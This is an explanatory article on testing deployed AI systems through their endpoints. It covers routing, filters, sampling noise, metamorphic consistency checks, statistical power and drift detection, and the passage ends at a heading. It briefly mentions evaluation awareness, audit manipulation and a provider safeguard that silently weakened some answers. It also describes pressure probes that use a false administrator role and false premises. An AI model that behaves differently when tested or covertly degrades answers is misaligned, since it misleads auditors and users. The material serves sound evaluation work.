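# Testing AI systems from outside through their endpoint: what it detects and what it cannot show

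## What an endpoint shows and what stability means

Companies that sell AI as a service rarely hand over the system itself. They run it on their own computers and give customers an endpoint, an address where a program can send requests and receive replies. Anyone with an account can therefore test the system from outside, using only those requests and replies, without seeing its internal workings. Most papers call this black-box testing, and an uncommon name for it is "boundary-external testing".

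A program called a harness usually runs the tests. It sends the requests, records and compares the replies, and reports a result. Any request sent as a test is a probe, even if it looks like a customer's ordinary question. A tester can use a harness to look for contradictions among a system's answers, or for changes that the provider never announced. Inferring from the results how the system would respond to requests that nobody has tried is harder.

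### The path of one request

Suppose a shop's website has a support assistant that runs on a language model rented from an AI company. A customer asks whether she can return headphones she has already opened.

In many deployments her message goes first to a router, a component that chooses which model will answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, from August 2025, describes one that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools and the user's stated intent. OpenAI kept retraining the router on signals such as users switching models, and smaller models answered once a user reached a usage limit. So two people could send the same sentence on the same day and get answers from different models.

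The shop's software also puts a system prompt before the customer's words, with instructions she never sees, such as the assistant's name and the rules on refunds. An input filter then checks the request for forbidden content. Anthropic, for example, runs automated classifiers on every user request to its models Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. If the request passes, the model starts to write. While writing, it may call tools, perhaps to look up the order or search the shop's policy documents, and use the results in the rest of its answer. An output filter monitors the reply. In GPT-Live, a voice system from OpenAI, such monitoring can interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the conversation. The order of these parts varies between deployments, and a tester can't see it.

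Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* shows typical replies to a program that calls the endpoint directly. They include fields for the model's name, the content, the reason the output stopped and the amount of text processed. When a classifier declines a request before any output, the reply is still marked as a success, with empty content and "refusal" as the stop reason, so a harness that checked only for error codes would count it as an answer. The reply also includes a short explanation in plain English. Anthropic warns developers that the wording of this explanation is not stable, so a harness that compared explanations word for word would report meaningless changes.

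Developers can also have a declined request passed automatically to a second model. The reply then names the model that produced it. For about an hour, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the second model without running the first, so one probe can affect which model answers the next. Anthropic doesn't publish the default routing for each model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks*, a page about its Inspect harness, explains that Inspect records which model served each reply. Any harness used on such an endpoint needs to do the same.

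The provider reports all these fields itself and can leave things out. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard against its use in developing frontier language models. The model still replied to such requests, but the safeguard made it less effective without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, 10,000 probes resembling ordinary traffic would draw about three such replies, each of which might pass for a mediocre answer. The company soon apologised and made the safeguard visible. Its explanation, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, was that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time.

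For a tester with an ordinary account, the division looks roughly like this:

- The tester sets the wording of each request, the earlier turns of the conversation, and the number and timing of the probes. Many endpoints also accept a choice of model, a system prompt of the tester's own and a few settings.
- Text comes back, along with whatever labels the provider attaches and the time the reply took.
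- The provider's own system prompt, the router's rules, the filters' thresholds, the documents the system retrieved, the model's internals and the date of the last update all stay hidden.

An outside test covers the whole system, and results for the model alone don't automatically carry over to it. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) makes this point for people who test deployed applications. A model that scores well on a public leaderboard may still fail once a company adds its own data, filters and workflows. The kinds of failure also differ, in that a bare model might invent a historical fact while a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy. The institute advises testers to access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and stored history in place.

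That advice is easy to break by accident. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, Willison pointed out that GPT-5.1 Auto, which routed ChatGPT users' questions, was not available through the company's application programming interface (API), the interface that other programs use. A harness that called the API was therefore testing a different system from the one ChatGPT's users had.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

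The shop's assistant may give two different replies to the same question even though nothing in the system has changed. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then samples a token, meaning it picks one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the candidates for the first word are "Yes" at 0.70, "No" at 0.20 and "That" at 0.10 when T is 1, they become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the software in principle always picks the most likely token.

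Any fixed request thus has an output distribution, the probability of each possible reply, and a single reply is one draw from it. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by a large group of mostly social scientists, therefore recommends that researchers report how many draws they took, at what temperature, and how the replies were distributed, rather than quote the most common one. Small changes of wording, order or language also shift the distribution. The agenda therefore calls for results across many paraphrases, because a comparison based on one prompt may not hold when that prompt is reworded.

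### Levels of access

Researchers classify testers by how much of a model they can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes its terms for these levels from computer security and software testing. Black-box access lets a tester design inputs and analyse outputs. Grey-box access adds some limited internal information, such as token probabilities. With white-box access, the tester has everything: the weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), the activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) and the ability to train the model further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats each level as including the one before.

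Papers differ on what counts as grey-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes control over the sampling method as grey-box, while *Frontier AI Auditing* lists temperature among the settings that a black-box tester should preferably have. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for the position of a firm that deploys another company's model and holds the logs, system prompts and document store but not the weights. The shop has this kind of access to its own assistant. For statistical testing, the useful definition is outputs plus token probabilities, because a tester who can read a probability off the reply doesn't have to estimate it from hundreds of samples.

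Black-box testing can involve the provider's cooperation. Charnock and colleagues' definition of black-box access includes several things that only a provider can grant, such as pre-release versions, raw reasoning traces and the ability to turn off safety filters. A tester with a customer account has less access.

### The case for testing from outside

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. An auditor who has only the training data, the training procedure, or the architecture without its weights cannot tell from these alone how the released model behaves, because the same data, procedure or architecture can produce many models that behave differently. Querying the released model gives evidence about that model. They compare this to crash-testing a car; an auditor who also has the weights can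 inspect every component.

Some of the advantages Cen and Alur list are practical. The test doesn't depend on the system's internals, so a harness written for one architecture works on the next as long as requests and replies keep their form. The provider reveals no trade secrets, and the tester can try situations that haven't come up yet. The tester also doesn't need the provider's cooperation. Cen and Alur note that some third-party auditors never notify the organisation they are auditing.

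This is an argument, not an experiment, and it claims too much at one point. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the endpoint treats probes and customers alike and stays the same after the test. The Fable 5 episode shows that an endpoint can treat some requests differently without notice. Evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to infer, that someone is testing it) is another reason for doubt. Cen and Alur themselves list developers' manipulation of audits as an open problem. Casper and colleagues go further, arguing that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. The narrower claim still holds and fits the Singapore guidance: testing from outside covers the assembled product, including its hidden prompt and filters, while inspecting the model alone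 does not.

### Three senses of stability

On Monday afternoon, a tester asks the shop's assistant whether a customer can return opened headphones, and it says yes, within 30 days. Ten minutes later the tester asks whether opening the box rules out a return, and it says yes again. The assistant lacks answer consistency, meaning that its replies to related questions contradict one another.

Suppose the tester sent the first question 100 times that Monday and 95 replies gave 30 days. A week later the tester sends it another 100 times and 60 replies give 14 days. The output distribution has changed, so the system was not stable over that week. The AI company may have updated the model, or the shop may have edited its system prompt. The change is not necessarily a fault, because the shop may have changed its policy, in which case the new answers are correct. Because providers can make such changes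 without notice, *AI Behavioral Science* calls findings about proprietary models "dated observations of a moving target".

In the third case, the tester has tried 2,000 questions about returns, all in English and all about purchases by card, and every answer was right. Then a customer who paid partly with a gift card asks in Portuguese, and the assistant invents a refund rule. This case involves no contradiction and no change, but the assistant lacks reliability on untested inputs, because the behaviour seen in the tests did not hold for a request outside them.

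None of these properties implies another, so calling a system "stable" means little without specifying the sense. An assistant that contradicts itself in the same way every week for a year is stable over time but inconsistent. If it switches its answer from 30 days to 14 overnight and applies the new figure everywhere, it is consistent on both dates but has changed between them. A harness that finds neither contradictions nor drift has still sampled only its own questions.

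### Telling a difference from chance

Because replies vary by chance, a harness needs a rule for deciding when a difference is big enough to report. Statisticians start from a null hypothesis, the dull assumption that a test tries to knock down. Take a coin, with the null hypothesis that it is fair. Twenty tosses give 15 heads. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, if the coin really is fair. Here it is about 0.041. (It is not the probability that the coin is fair, which is a common misreading.)

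A tester who decides in advance to call a coin biased if 20 tosses give 15 or more heads, or 5 or fewer, will wrongly call a fair coin biased about 4% of the time. This mistake is a false alarm, or Type I error, and the highest false-alarm rate the tester will accept is the significance level, often 5%. Failing to detect a biased coin is a miss, or Type II error. Power is the probability of detecting a real bias, and it depends on the size of the bias and the amount of data. This rule has a power of about 80% against a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, but only about 13% against one that lands heads 60% of the time. With 200 tosses and a similar false-alarm rate, power against the 60% coin rises to about 79%.

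For an endpoint, the null hypothesis might be that this week's replies come from the same output distribution as last week's. A test of whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution is called a two-sample test. As in the coin example, a harness that sends 20 probes and reports no difference may have had little chance of finding one.

A statistical test can reject the null hypothesis but cannot confirm it, an asymmetry that Cen and Alur consider important for audits. Their example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but do not specify the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that a tool is fair, and the tool is fair, collecting more data will not produce the required significance.

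The choice of null hypothesis also determines who is at a disadvantage when evidence is scarce. If a system is presumed to comply, the auditor has to prove otherwise, and the provider gains by disclosing little. Cen and Alur show that an auditor can instead presume non-compliance, which gives the provider a reason to supply data. A tester checking stability over time can likewise presume that the endpoint has drifted by more than a tolerable amount, and drop that presumption only when the replies are numerous enough and close enough to earlier ones to rule it out. Twenty probes would rarely be enough to rule out that much drift.

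## Finding contradictions among a system's answers

When the shop's assistant contradicted itself about opened headphones, the tester could tell, without knowing the shop's policy, that one of the answers was wrong. Checking for contradictions is therefore cheaper than checking answers against a key, which someone must be paid to write. It also works for questions nobody can answer yet, such as who will win an election in 2028.

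A test harness starts with a relation that correct answers must satisfy, for example that two wordings of the same question have the same answer. It generates and sends requests to which the relation applies. It then reduces each reply to something a program can compare, such as "yes", "no" or a probability, and flags every set of replies that breaks the relation.

### Relations in place of an answer key

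The idea comes from software testing. Suppose a programmer wants to test a sine function but has no table of correct values. She knows that the sine of x equals the sine of 180° − x, so she runs the function at 40° and at 140°. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the function has a bug. Software testers call this metamorphic testing, and they call the rule that connects the two runs a metamorphic relation. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to a 1998 technical report from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

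Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave a general form for machine learning. Write f(x) for the system's answer to request x. A check consists of a condition P on requests and a condition Q on answers, chosen so that whenever P holds for some requests, Q holds for their correct answers. The system is consistent with respect to the check if, for all requests,

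P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

One set of requests that satisfies P but gets answers that violate Q is enough to show that the system is inconsistent. Proving that it is consistent for every possible input is much harder.

These are common relations for language models:

| Relation | Related requests | What correct answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Can I return opened headphones?" and "Is a return possible once I've opened the headphones?" | Same answer |
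| Reordering | One multiple-choice question with its options in two orders | Same option, whatever its letter |
| Negation | Will A happen? Will A fail to happen? | The two probabilities sum to 1 |
| Implication | Will the bridge open by June? By December? | P(June) is no higher than P(December) |
| And/or | A, B, both, at least one | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| Conditional | A; B if A happens; both | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |

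Short replies are the easiest to reduce to comparable claims. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) used multiple-choice questions so that comparing two replies meant comparing two letters. Free text needs a second model as a judge, and even numerical answers must be extracted carefully. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven current models for probabilities. Some replies opened with the answer and others ended with it, with other numbers in the explanation. Re-reading every reply under one set of rules changed 125 of the 1,890 answers recorded for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Potash checked each change by hand. Keeping the first readings could have led to reports of contradictions that the model never produced.

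### The repeat-query baseline

Before attributing a contradiction to a change in wording, a tester has to know how often the system's answers contradict each other when the wording stays the same. The tester can measure this by sending the identical request many times.

Suppose one wording of the headphones question gets 7 yes replies out of 10, and another gets 4 out of 10. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, takes as its null hypothesis that wording makes no difference, so the 11 yes replies are a random 11 of the 20. Under that hypothesis, a split at least as uneven as 7 and 4, in either direction, has a probability of about 0.37. This probability is the p-value, and it is too high to show that wording affects the answer. With 100 requests per wording, the same gap of 30 percentage points (70 yes replies against 40) gives a p-value below 0.0001.

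Harnesses usually compare many pairs of wordings. Testing 500 pairs at the 5% level would produce up to 25 false alarms on average if the system's answers didn't depend on wording. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.0001. The difference in the 70–40 pair would still be significant at that level.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared exact repeats with reworded inputs on two small older models at temperature zero. Under exact repeats, the number of different texts divided by the number of runs averaged about 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b. With reworded inputs, these figures rose to 0.57 and 0.27. Rewording added a good deal of variation, but a tester without the exact-repeat baseline would have attributed all of the variation to it. The figures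 also count any difference in the text, so two replies that make the same claim in different words count as different.

A system sometimes changes its claim when it receives the same request again. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) gave models faulty programs and asked which lines contained the bug, sending each case 13 times at temperature zero. Some of these identical requests produced different sets of lines.

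A system that answers yes 7 times and no 3 times to the same yes-or-no question has contradicted itself, even if the tester uses those answers as a baseline. Because the wording didn't change, something else must have caused the contradiction.

### Why replies differ at temperature zero

Commercial endpoints often give different replies to identical requests, even at temperature zero, where the software should always pick the most likely token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns its customers about this, and cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on one test suite varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero.

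The usual explanation begins with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a machine that keeps three adds 23.4 to 1,230 and gets 1,250. Because of this rounding, the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide the work among many cores, and many people believe the order of additions depends on which core finishes first.

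Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues, argues that this misses the main cause. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time, however many cores it has. Results vary on a live endpoint because the server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add up the parts. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. The server would give the same outputs if it received exactly the same traffic again, but a tester controls only a tiny part of that traffic.

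A difference in the last digit matters when two tokens are nearly tied. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.4501 and "No" 0.4499, a tiny shift can make the software write "No" instead, and the rest of the answer then builds on that word. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured such shifts on four models that each fit on one GPU. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, and those near 0 or 1 much less, so a confident answer is less likely to flip. They suggest that a tester who can see token probabilities may be able to estimate this variation from a single run. They still attribute the changing order partly to the scheduling of parallel threads, which Thinking Machines rejects as the cause. On both accounts, other people's requests affect the arithmetic.

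Thinking Machines' remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical runs at temperature zero produced 80 distinct completions with ordinary software and one with the new version. Willison (2025) noted that the code released with the post makes the open model Qwen3-8B run deterministically. Only a server's operator can install this software, so a tester with a customer account has to measure the variation instead, preferably with repeats spread over busy and quiet hours. Potash found that most reasoning models give the user no control over temperature, so many current endpoints don't offer temperature zero.

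### Forecasts that cannot all be right

Probabilities allow finer checks than yes and no. Suppose a system gives event A a probability of 0.60, and gives 0.55 to A not happening. These sum to 1.15. Now treat the probabilities as prices. A forecaster who believes them will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if A happens, and 0.55 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the forecaster has spent 1.15 to receive 1 and loses 0.15 whatever happens. (If the prices summed to less than 1, the other side would buy both tickets from the forecaster.)

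Fluri and colleagues built 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants and gave them to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, taking the median of several runs. They scored violations from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. For negation, the score is how far the two probabilities' sum is from 1, so the pair above would score 0.15 and not count as strong. GPT-4 strongly violated negation on 10.9% of pairs, paraphrase on 12.5% of questions and Bayes' rule on 58.8% of sets. (Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equal P(B given A) × P(A).) GPT-3.5-turbo's figures were 52.6%, 30.8% and 68.6%. As a baseline for paraphrase, they sent the same question four times and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations.

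Both models are long out of date, but two other results from the same work still matter for the method. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling can't change who is winning, yet across 200,000 such boards Leela's rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. So a very capable system can contradict itself badly on rare inputs. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many serious failures when they searched for boards likely to produce inconsistent ratings instead of choosing boards at random, so a harness that picks its questions at random may miss most of the contradictions.

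Paleka and colleagues extended the approach to ten relations and scored them all in one unit. A simple distance from 1 treats forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 for an event and its negation the same as 0.89 and 0.01, because both sums miss by 0.10. But 0.89 leaves 0.11 for the negation, eleven times the stated figure. Their score is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a particular kind of market. There, a trader who moves an event's price from p to p′ gains ln p′ − ln p if the event happens, and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. For a forecast of a for an event and b for its negation, the best the trader can do is to move the prices to a consistent pair, chosen so that the profit is the same either way. This gives

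V = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

The score is zero when b = 1 − a. It is about 0.010 for the pair 0.50 and 0.60, and about 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01. For 0.60 and 0.55, the trader moves the price of A to about 0.526 and guarantees a profit of about 0.023. This is less than the 0.15 above because the price in this market moves as the trader buys.

They counted a set of forecasts as a failure if its inconsistency score was 0.01 or higher, which is the score of an election forecast that gives two parties a combined 110%. Most forecasters answered 500 sets of questions per relation, drawn from prediction markets and news articles, with each question in a separate request. OpenAI's o1-preview answered only 50 per relation because of its cost. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed negation on 58% of the prediction-market sets and 52% of the news sets, and paraphrase on 56% and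 53%. It failed implication less often, on 27% and 18%. The threshold is also the allowance for noise, so some of these failures may be ordinary variation between runs.

Paleka and colleagues also tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. Across forecasters, violations of the conditional relation correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on the prediction-market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For negation the figures were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be more accurate. A harness that relies on negation alone is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. The set of forecasters was small, and Paleka and colleagues caution that part of the correlation arises because better models are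 both more consistent and more accurate.

### Contradictions in current models

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, studied a GPT-5.1 forecaster that searches the web before it answers. For each question, they had another model write the opposite question, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must come true, and a chain of events, each broader than the last. The probabilities for a question and its opposite should sum to 100%, as should those for the alternatives, and the probabilities along a chain should never fall as the events get broader. The forecaster, which received each question separately, broke all three kinds of rule. Averaging ten runs per question cut violations of the sum rules by about 42% and violations along the chains by about 53%.

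These reductions give a rough idea of how much of the inconsistency was noise. If the violations are squared errors and the runs are independent, averaging ten runs should remove 90% of the part due to chance. A drop of 42% then implies that chance made up a little under half of the total, and that averaging more runs would not remove the rest. One possible reason is that related questions lead to different searches, so the forecaster works from different evidence for each question.

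Potash's experiment removes that possibility by putting all the evidence in the request. A typical item concerns a textile plant that may close by the end of the year. The model sees reports from several newspapers, along with a record of how often each has been right, and has to judge whether one of them, the Gazette, is careful or careless. Separate requests ask for the probability that the plant closes, the probability that the Gazette is careful, and the probability of closure in each case. Correct answers obey the law of total probability:

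P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes given careful) + P(careless) × P(closes given careless).

The harness compares a model's direct answer with the figure implied by its other answers, which for this item is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or about 0.307. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, and a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%.

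Potash asked some items in three wordings to separate noise from settled disagreement. If a model is coherent but erratic, its gaps scatter around zero, so their average shrinks towards zero, whereas the average stays away from zero if its judgments really conflict. The "persistent gap" estimates the typical size of that average after subtracting the noise remaining with three wordings.

| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Rewording noise |
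|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 |

The persistent gap is a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large values, so it can exceed the mean gap. DeepSeek V4-Pro is almost exact on most items and far off on a few.

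GLM 5.3's gaps mostly average out over the wordings, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's persist, so a customer could improve GLM's answers by asking several times, but Gemini's much less. Asking each question once would not reveal this difference, because the two models have the same mean gap and similar noise. The intervals are wide because they rest on 83 cases, and the data don't show whether Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol is more coherent.

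These models had little trouble with simple rules. Their probabilities for a full set of alternatives typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. The larger gaps came from items that chained several judgments, especially when the evidence was verbal ("usually", "most sources are careful"). Longer reasoning didn't make the answers more coherent. The two most coherent models used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Grok, GLM and Gemini used between 4,400 and 7,200. A harness for current models needs to test relations among several inferred quantities, because the models are likely to pass a negation check on a self-contained question.

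### Pressure over several turns

The checks so far send each request in a new conversation. Within a conversation, users also push back, make false assumptions and ask again, which may lead a system to contradict itself even if it answers consistently across separate conversations.

One small test for contradictions asks a system about its own abilities, such as whether it can browse the internet, under three pressure conditions. In the first, the harness rewords the question, from "Can you browse the internet?" to "Could you fetch live information for me?" In the second, it gives the system a false role, for instance by addressing it as one with administrator access. In the third, it includes a false premise ("Since you can browse the web…"), which the system should correct before going on.

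Each condition has single questions and short conversations that put increasing pressure on the model. One conversation begins by suggesting that the model has internet access, then asks it to assume that it does and report the weather. A model that declines both times gets full marks. A scorer rates each reply or conversation from 0 to 4 and divides by 4. Recovering later in a conversation reduces the penalty for an earlier failure but does not remove it.

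A trial run on three small, older open models gave average scores of 0.557 for Phi-3-mini, 0.683 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.570 for TinyLlama. These results don't show how the large systems now in use would score. The first scoring method relied on text patterns and a small model, and a manual review found many wrong scores. A large model with a strict rubric then replaced it, and a manual check of a sample of the new scores found no errors.

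The rubric also marks down false claims of ability, which mixes accuracy with consistency. A model that wrongly claimed internet access under every wording of the question would be consistent and still lose marks. Scoring accuracy requires knowing what the system can do, which may be unclear from the endpoint alone. If the endpoint connects to a search tool, "Yes, I can check that for you" may be true.

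Pressure tests are also hard to interpret because a system should sometimes change its answer. "Are you sure?" adds no evidence, so a switch from 30 days to 14 shows that at least one answer was wrong. But if the customer writes that she has the returns policy in front of her and the limit is 14 days, that is evidence, and the assistant may be right to reconsider. The harness can count a reversal as a contradiction only if the added turn contains no relevant information, or information that the tester knows is false and the system had the means to reject.

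### From a contradiction to an error

If the relation is sound, a contradiction proves that at least one of the answers is wrong. When all the requests share one right answer, the contradiction also sets a minimum number of errors. In the Fisher example, 70 of the 100 replies to one wording were yes, as were 40 of the 100 replies to the other, for a total of 110 yes and 90 no. At least 90 of the 200 replies were therefore wrong, whatever the shop's policy is. For the forecasts of 0.60 and 0.55, the two errors must add up to at least 0.15.

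The contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, and Potash's data suggest that no general rule would. Potash could check because each item has a known correct probability. On items with large gaps, Gemini's direct answer was farther from the truth than the figure implied by its other answers in 64% of cases, compared with 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Always using the implied figure on these items would have made most of Gemini's answers more accurate and most of Haiku's less accurate.

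A large gap can mark answers that deserve checking. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, because two figures far apart can't both be close to the truth.

Agreement among a system's answers is weaker evidence than contradiction, because the answers can all be wrong. An assistant that answers 14 days to every wording of a question passes every paraphrase check, even when the policy is 30 days. A system that has no information about the answers can also satisfy the rules of probability. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes one that, for questions with three possible labels, assigns a probability of 1/3 to any single label and 2/3 to any two together. It would satisfy every identity the paper checks. Paleka and colleagues make the same point about a forecaster that always answers 50%, which passes their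 negation and paraphrase checks.

A developer can also raise consistency without raising accuracy. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to derive the opposite question and answer both together, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model without special training reconcile the related forecasts of their GPT-5.1 system, the forecasts became fully consistent, but their Brier score was about 4% worse. A reconciler that they trained, which was also given the forecaster's reasoning, removed more than 80% of the violations and improved the Brier score by about 9%. An outside tester who sees only that consistency improved can't tell whether accuracy did too.

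This matters more once developers train on such checks, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) lists several methods for doing so. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing checks at random from a large set, or having an adversary generate checks that a model is likely to fail. Even then, passing counts as evidence of accuracy only if testers also compare some of the model's answers with known answers.

### When the harness is at fault

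A flagged contradiction may be an error in the test harness. If a model judges whether two replies conflict, its mistakes can outnumber the real contradictions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pairs really conflict, and the judge catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the pairs that agree. It flags 16 real contradictions and 49 false ones, so about three in four flags are wrong. The tester can correct the total if a person labels random samples of both flagged and unflagged pairs. The unflagged sample is needed to estimate how many contradictions the judge missed. With an observed flag rate r, a false-flag rate f and a detection rate d, the true rate is (r − f)/(d − f), which here gives (0.065 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 2%. This corrects the overall rate, but a person still has to check each flagged pair before anyone acts on it.

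The tester can also be wrong about how two questions are related. "Can I return opened headphones?" and "Will you refund opened headphones?" look like paraphrases, but a shop may accept a return and give only store credit. A question meant as the negation of another can miss a case. Fluri and colleagues paired a question about whether over half of the US Senate would be women in 2035 with one about whether half or fewer would be. Had they written "under half", neither question would have covered an evenly divided Senate, and probabilities that summed to less than 1 could have been correct.

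They removed invalid paraphrases by hand, and still list misread ones among the limits of their work. Paleka and colleagues, who had thousands of sets to check, used a further model call to reject questions that didn't fit the intended relation. This takes less labor than checking by hand but reintroduces judge error. Sending a suspicious pair to several unrelated systems can help. If they all appear to contradict themselves on it, the pair is probably flawed, though models with similar training may share a real mistake.

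The assistant may also be right to answer differently when the context differs, for example if one customer has mentioned a gift card, the sale took place in another country, or a holiday extension has just ended. Testers can control for this by writing the relevant facts into every request and starting each one in a new conversation with the same account and settings. The harness should also check that the same model served both replies. Replies to a lawyer's wording and a teenager's can differ in tone or detail without contradicting each other, as long as their claims agree.

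When a request is sent can also affect the answer. If a test harness sends every request in one wording on Monday and every request in the other on Tuesday, an overnight update to the system will look like an effect of wording. Sending both wordings in random order over the same hours spreads any such change evenly across them.

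## Detecting changes at an endpoint over time

On 5 August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic began sending some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming feature, inputs of up to a million tokens. Those requests got worse replies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing on 4 September. Two more bugs appeared in late August. One put Thai or Chinese characters into some replies to English questions, and the other could make the software discard the most likely token. Users had complained since early August, but the company found their complaints hard to distinguish from the usual feedback.

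The endpoint's address and the model's name stayed the same throughout. Anthropic's own evaluations also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

A provider may also retrain the model, store its weights with fewer digits to save money, edit the system prompt, or move to other software or hardware, all without changing the model's name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which an altered system prompt reached users of Grok, the assistant on the social network X. Grok's developer blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

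An outside tester could have missed the routing error. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, 100 independent probes would have had a 55% chance of reaching a faulty server at least once. At 16%, 20 probes would have had a 97% chance. But a tester's probes may not have been independent, because Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky": once a wrong server had answered a request, follow-ups were likely to go to the same server. If all 20 probes from one account went to one server, the chance of seeing the fault would fall from 97% to 16%. A tester who did see it would then see it in every reply, and might conclude that it affected everyone.

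Statisticians allow for such clumping by using a smaller effective sample size in their calculations. If every pair of probes has correlation r, n probes carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so 20 probes with a correlation of 0.5 count as about two. A harness can reduce the correlation by starting each probe in a new conversation, using several accounts and spreading the probes over time.

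Monitoring an endpoint means testing it repeatedly, so each test has to be cheap. DailyBench, a public project, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day. Its developer stopped after 40 days, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to the cost of $5 a day. Cheaper methods use very short replies and compare them with replies from an earlier date using a two-sample test, rather than marking answers right or wrong.

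### Fingerprints from short replies

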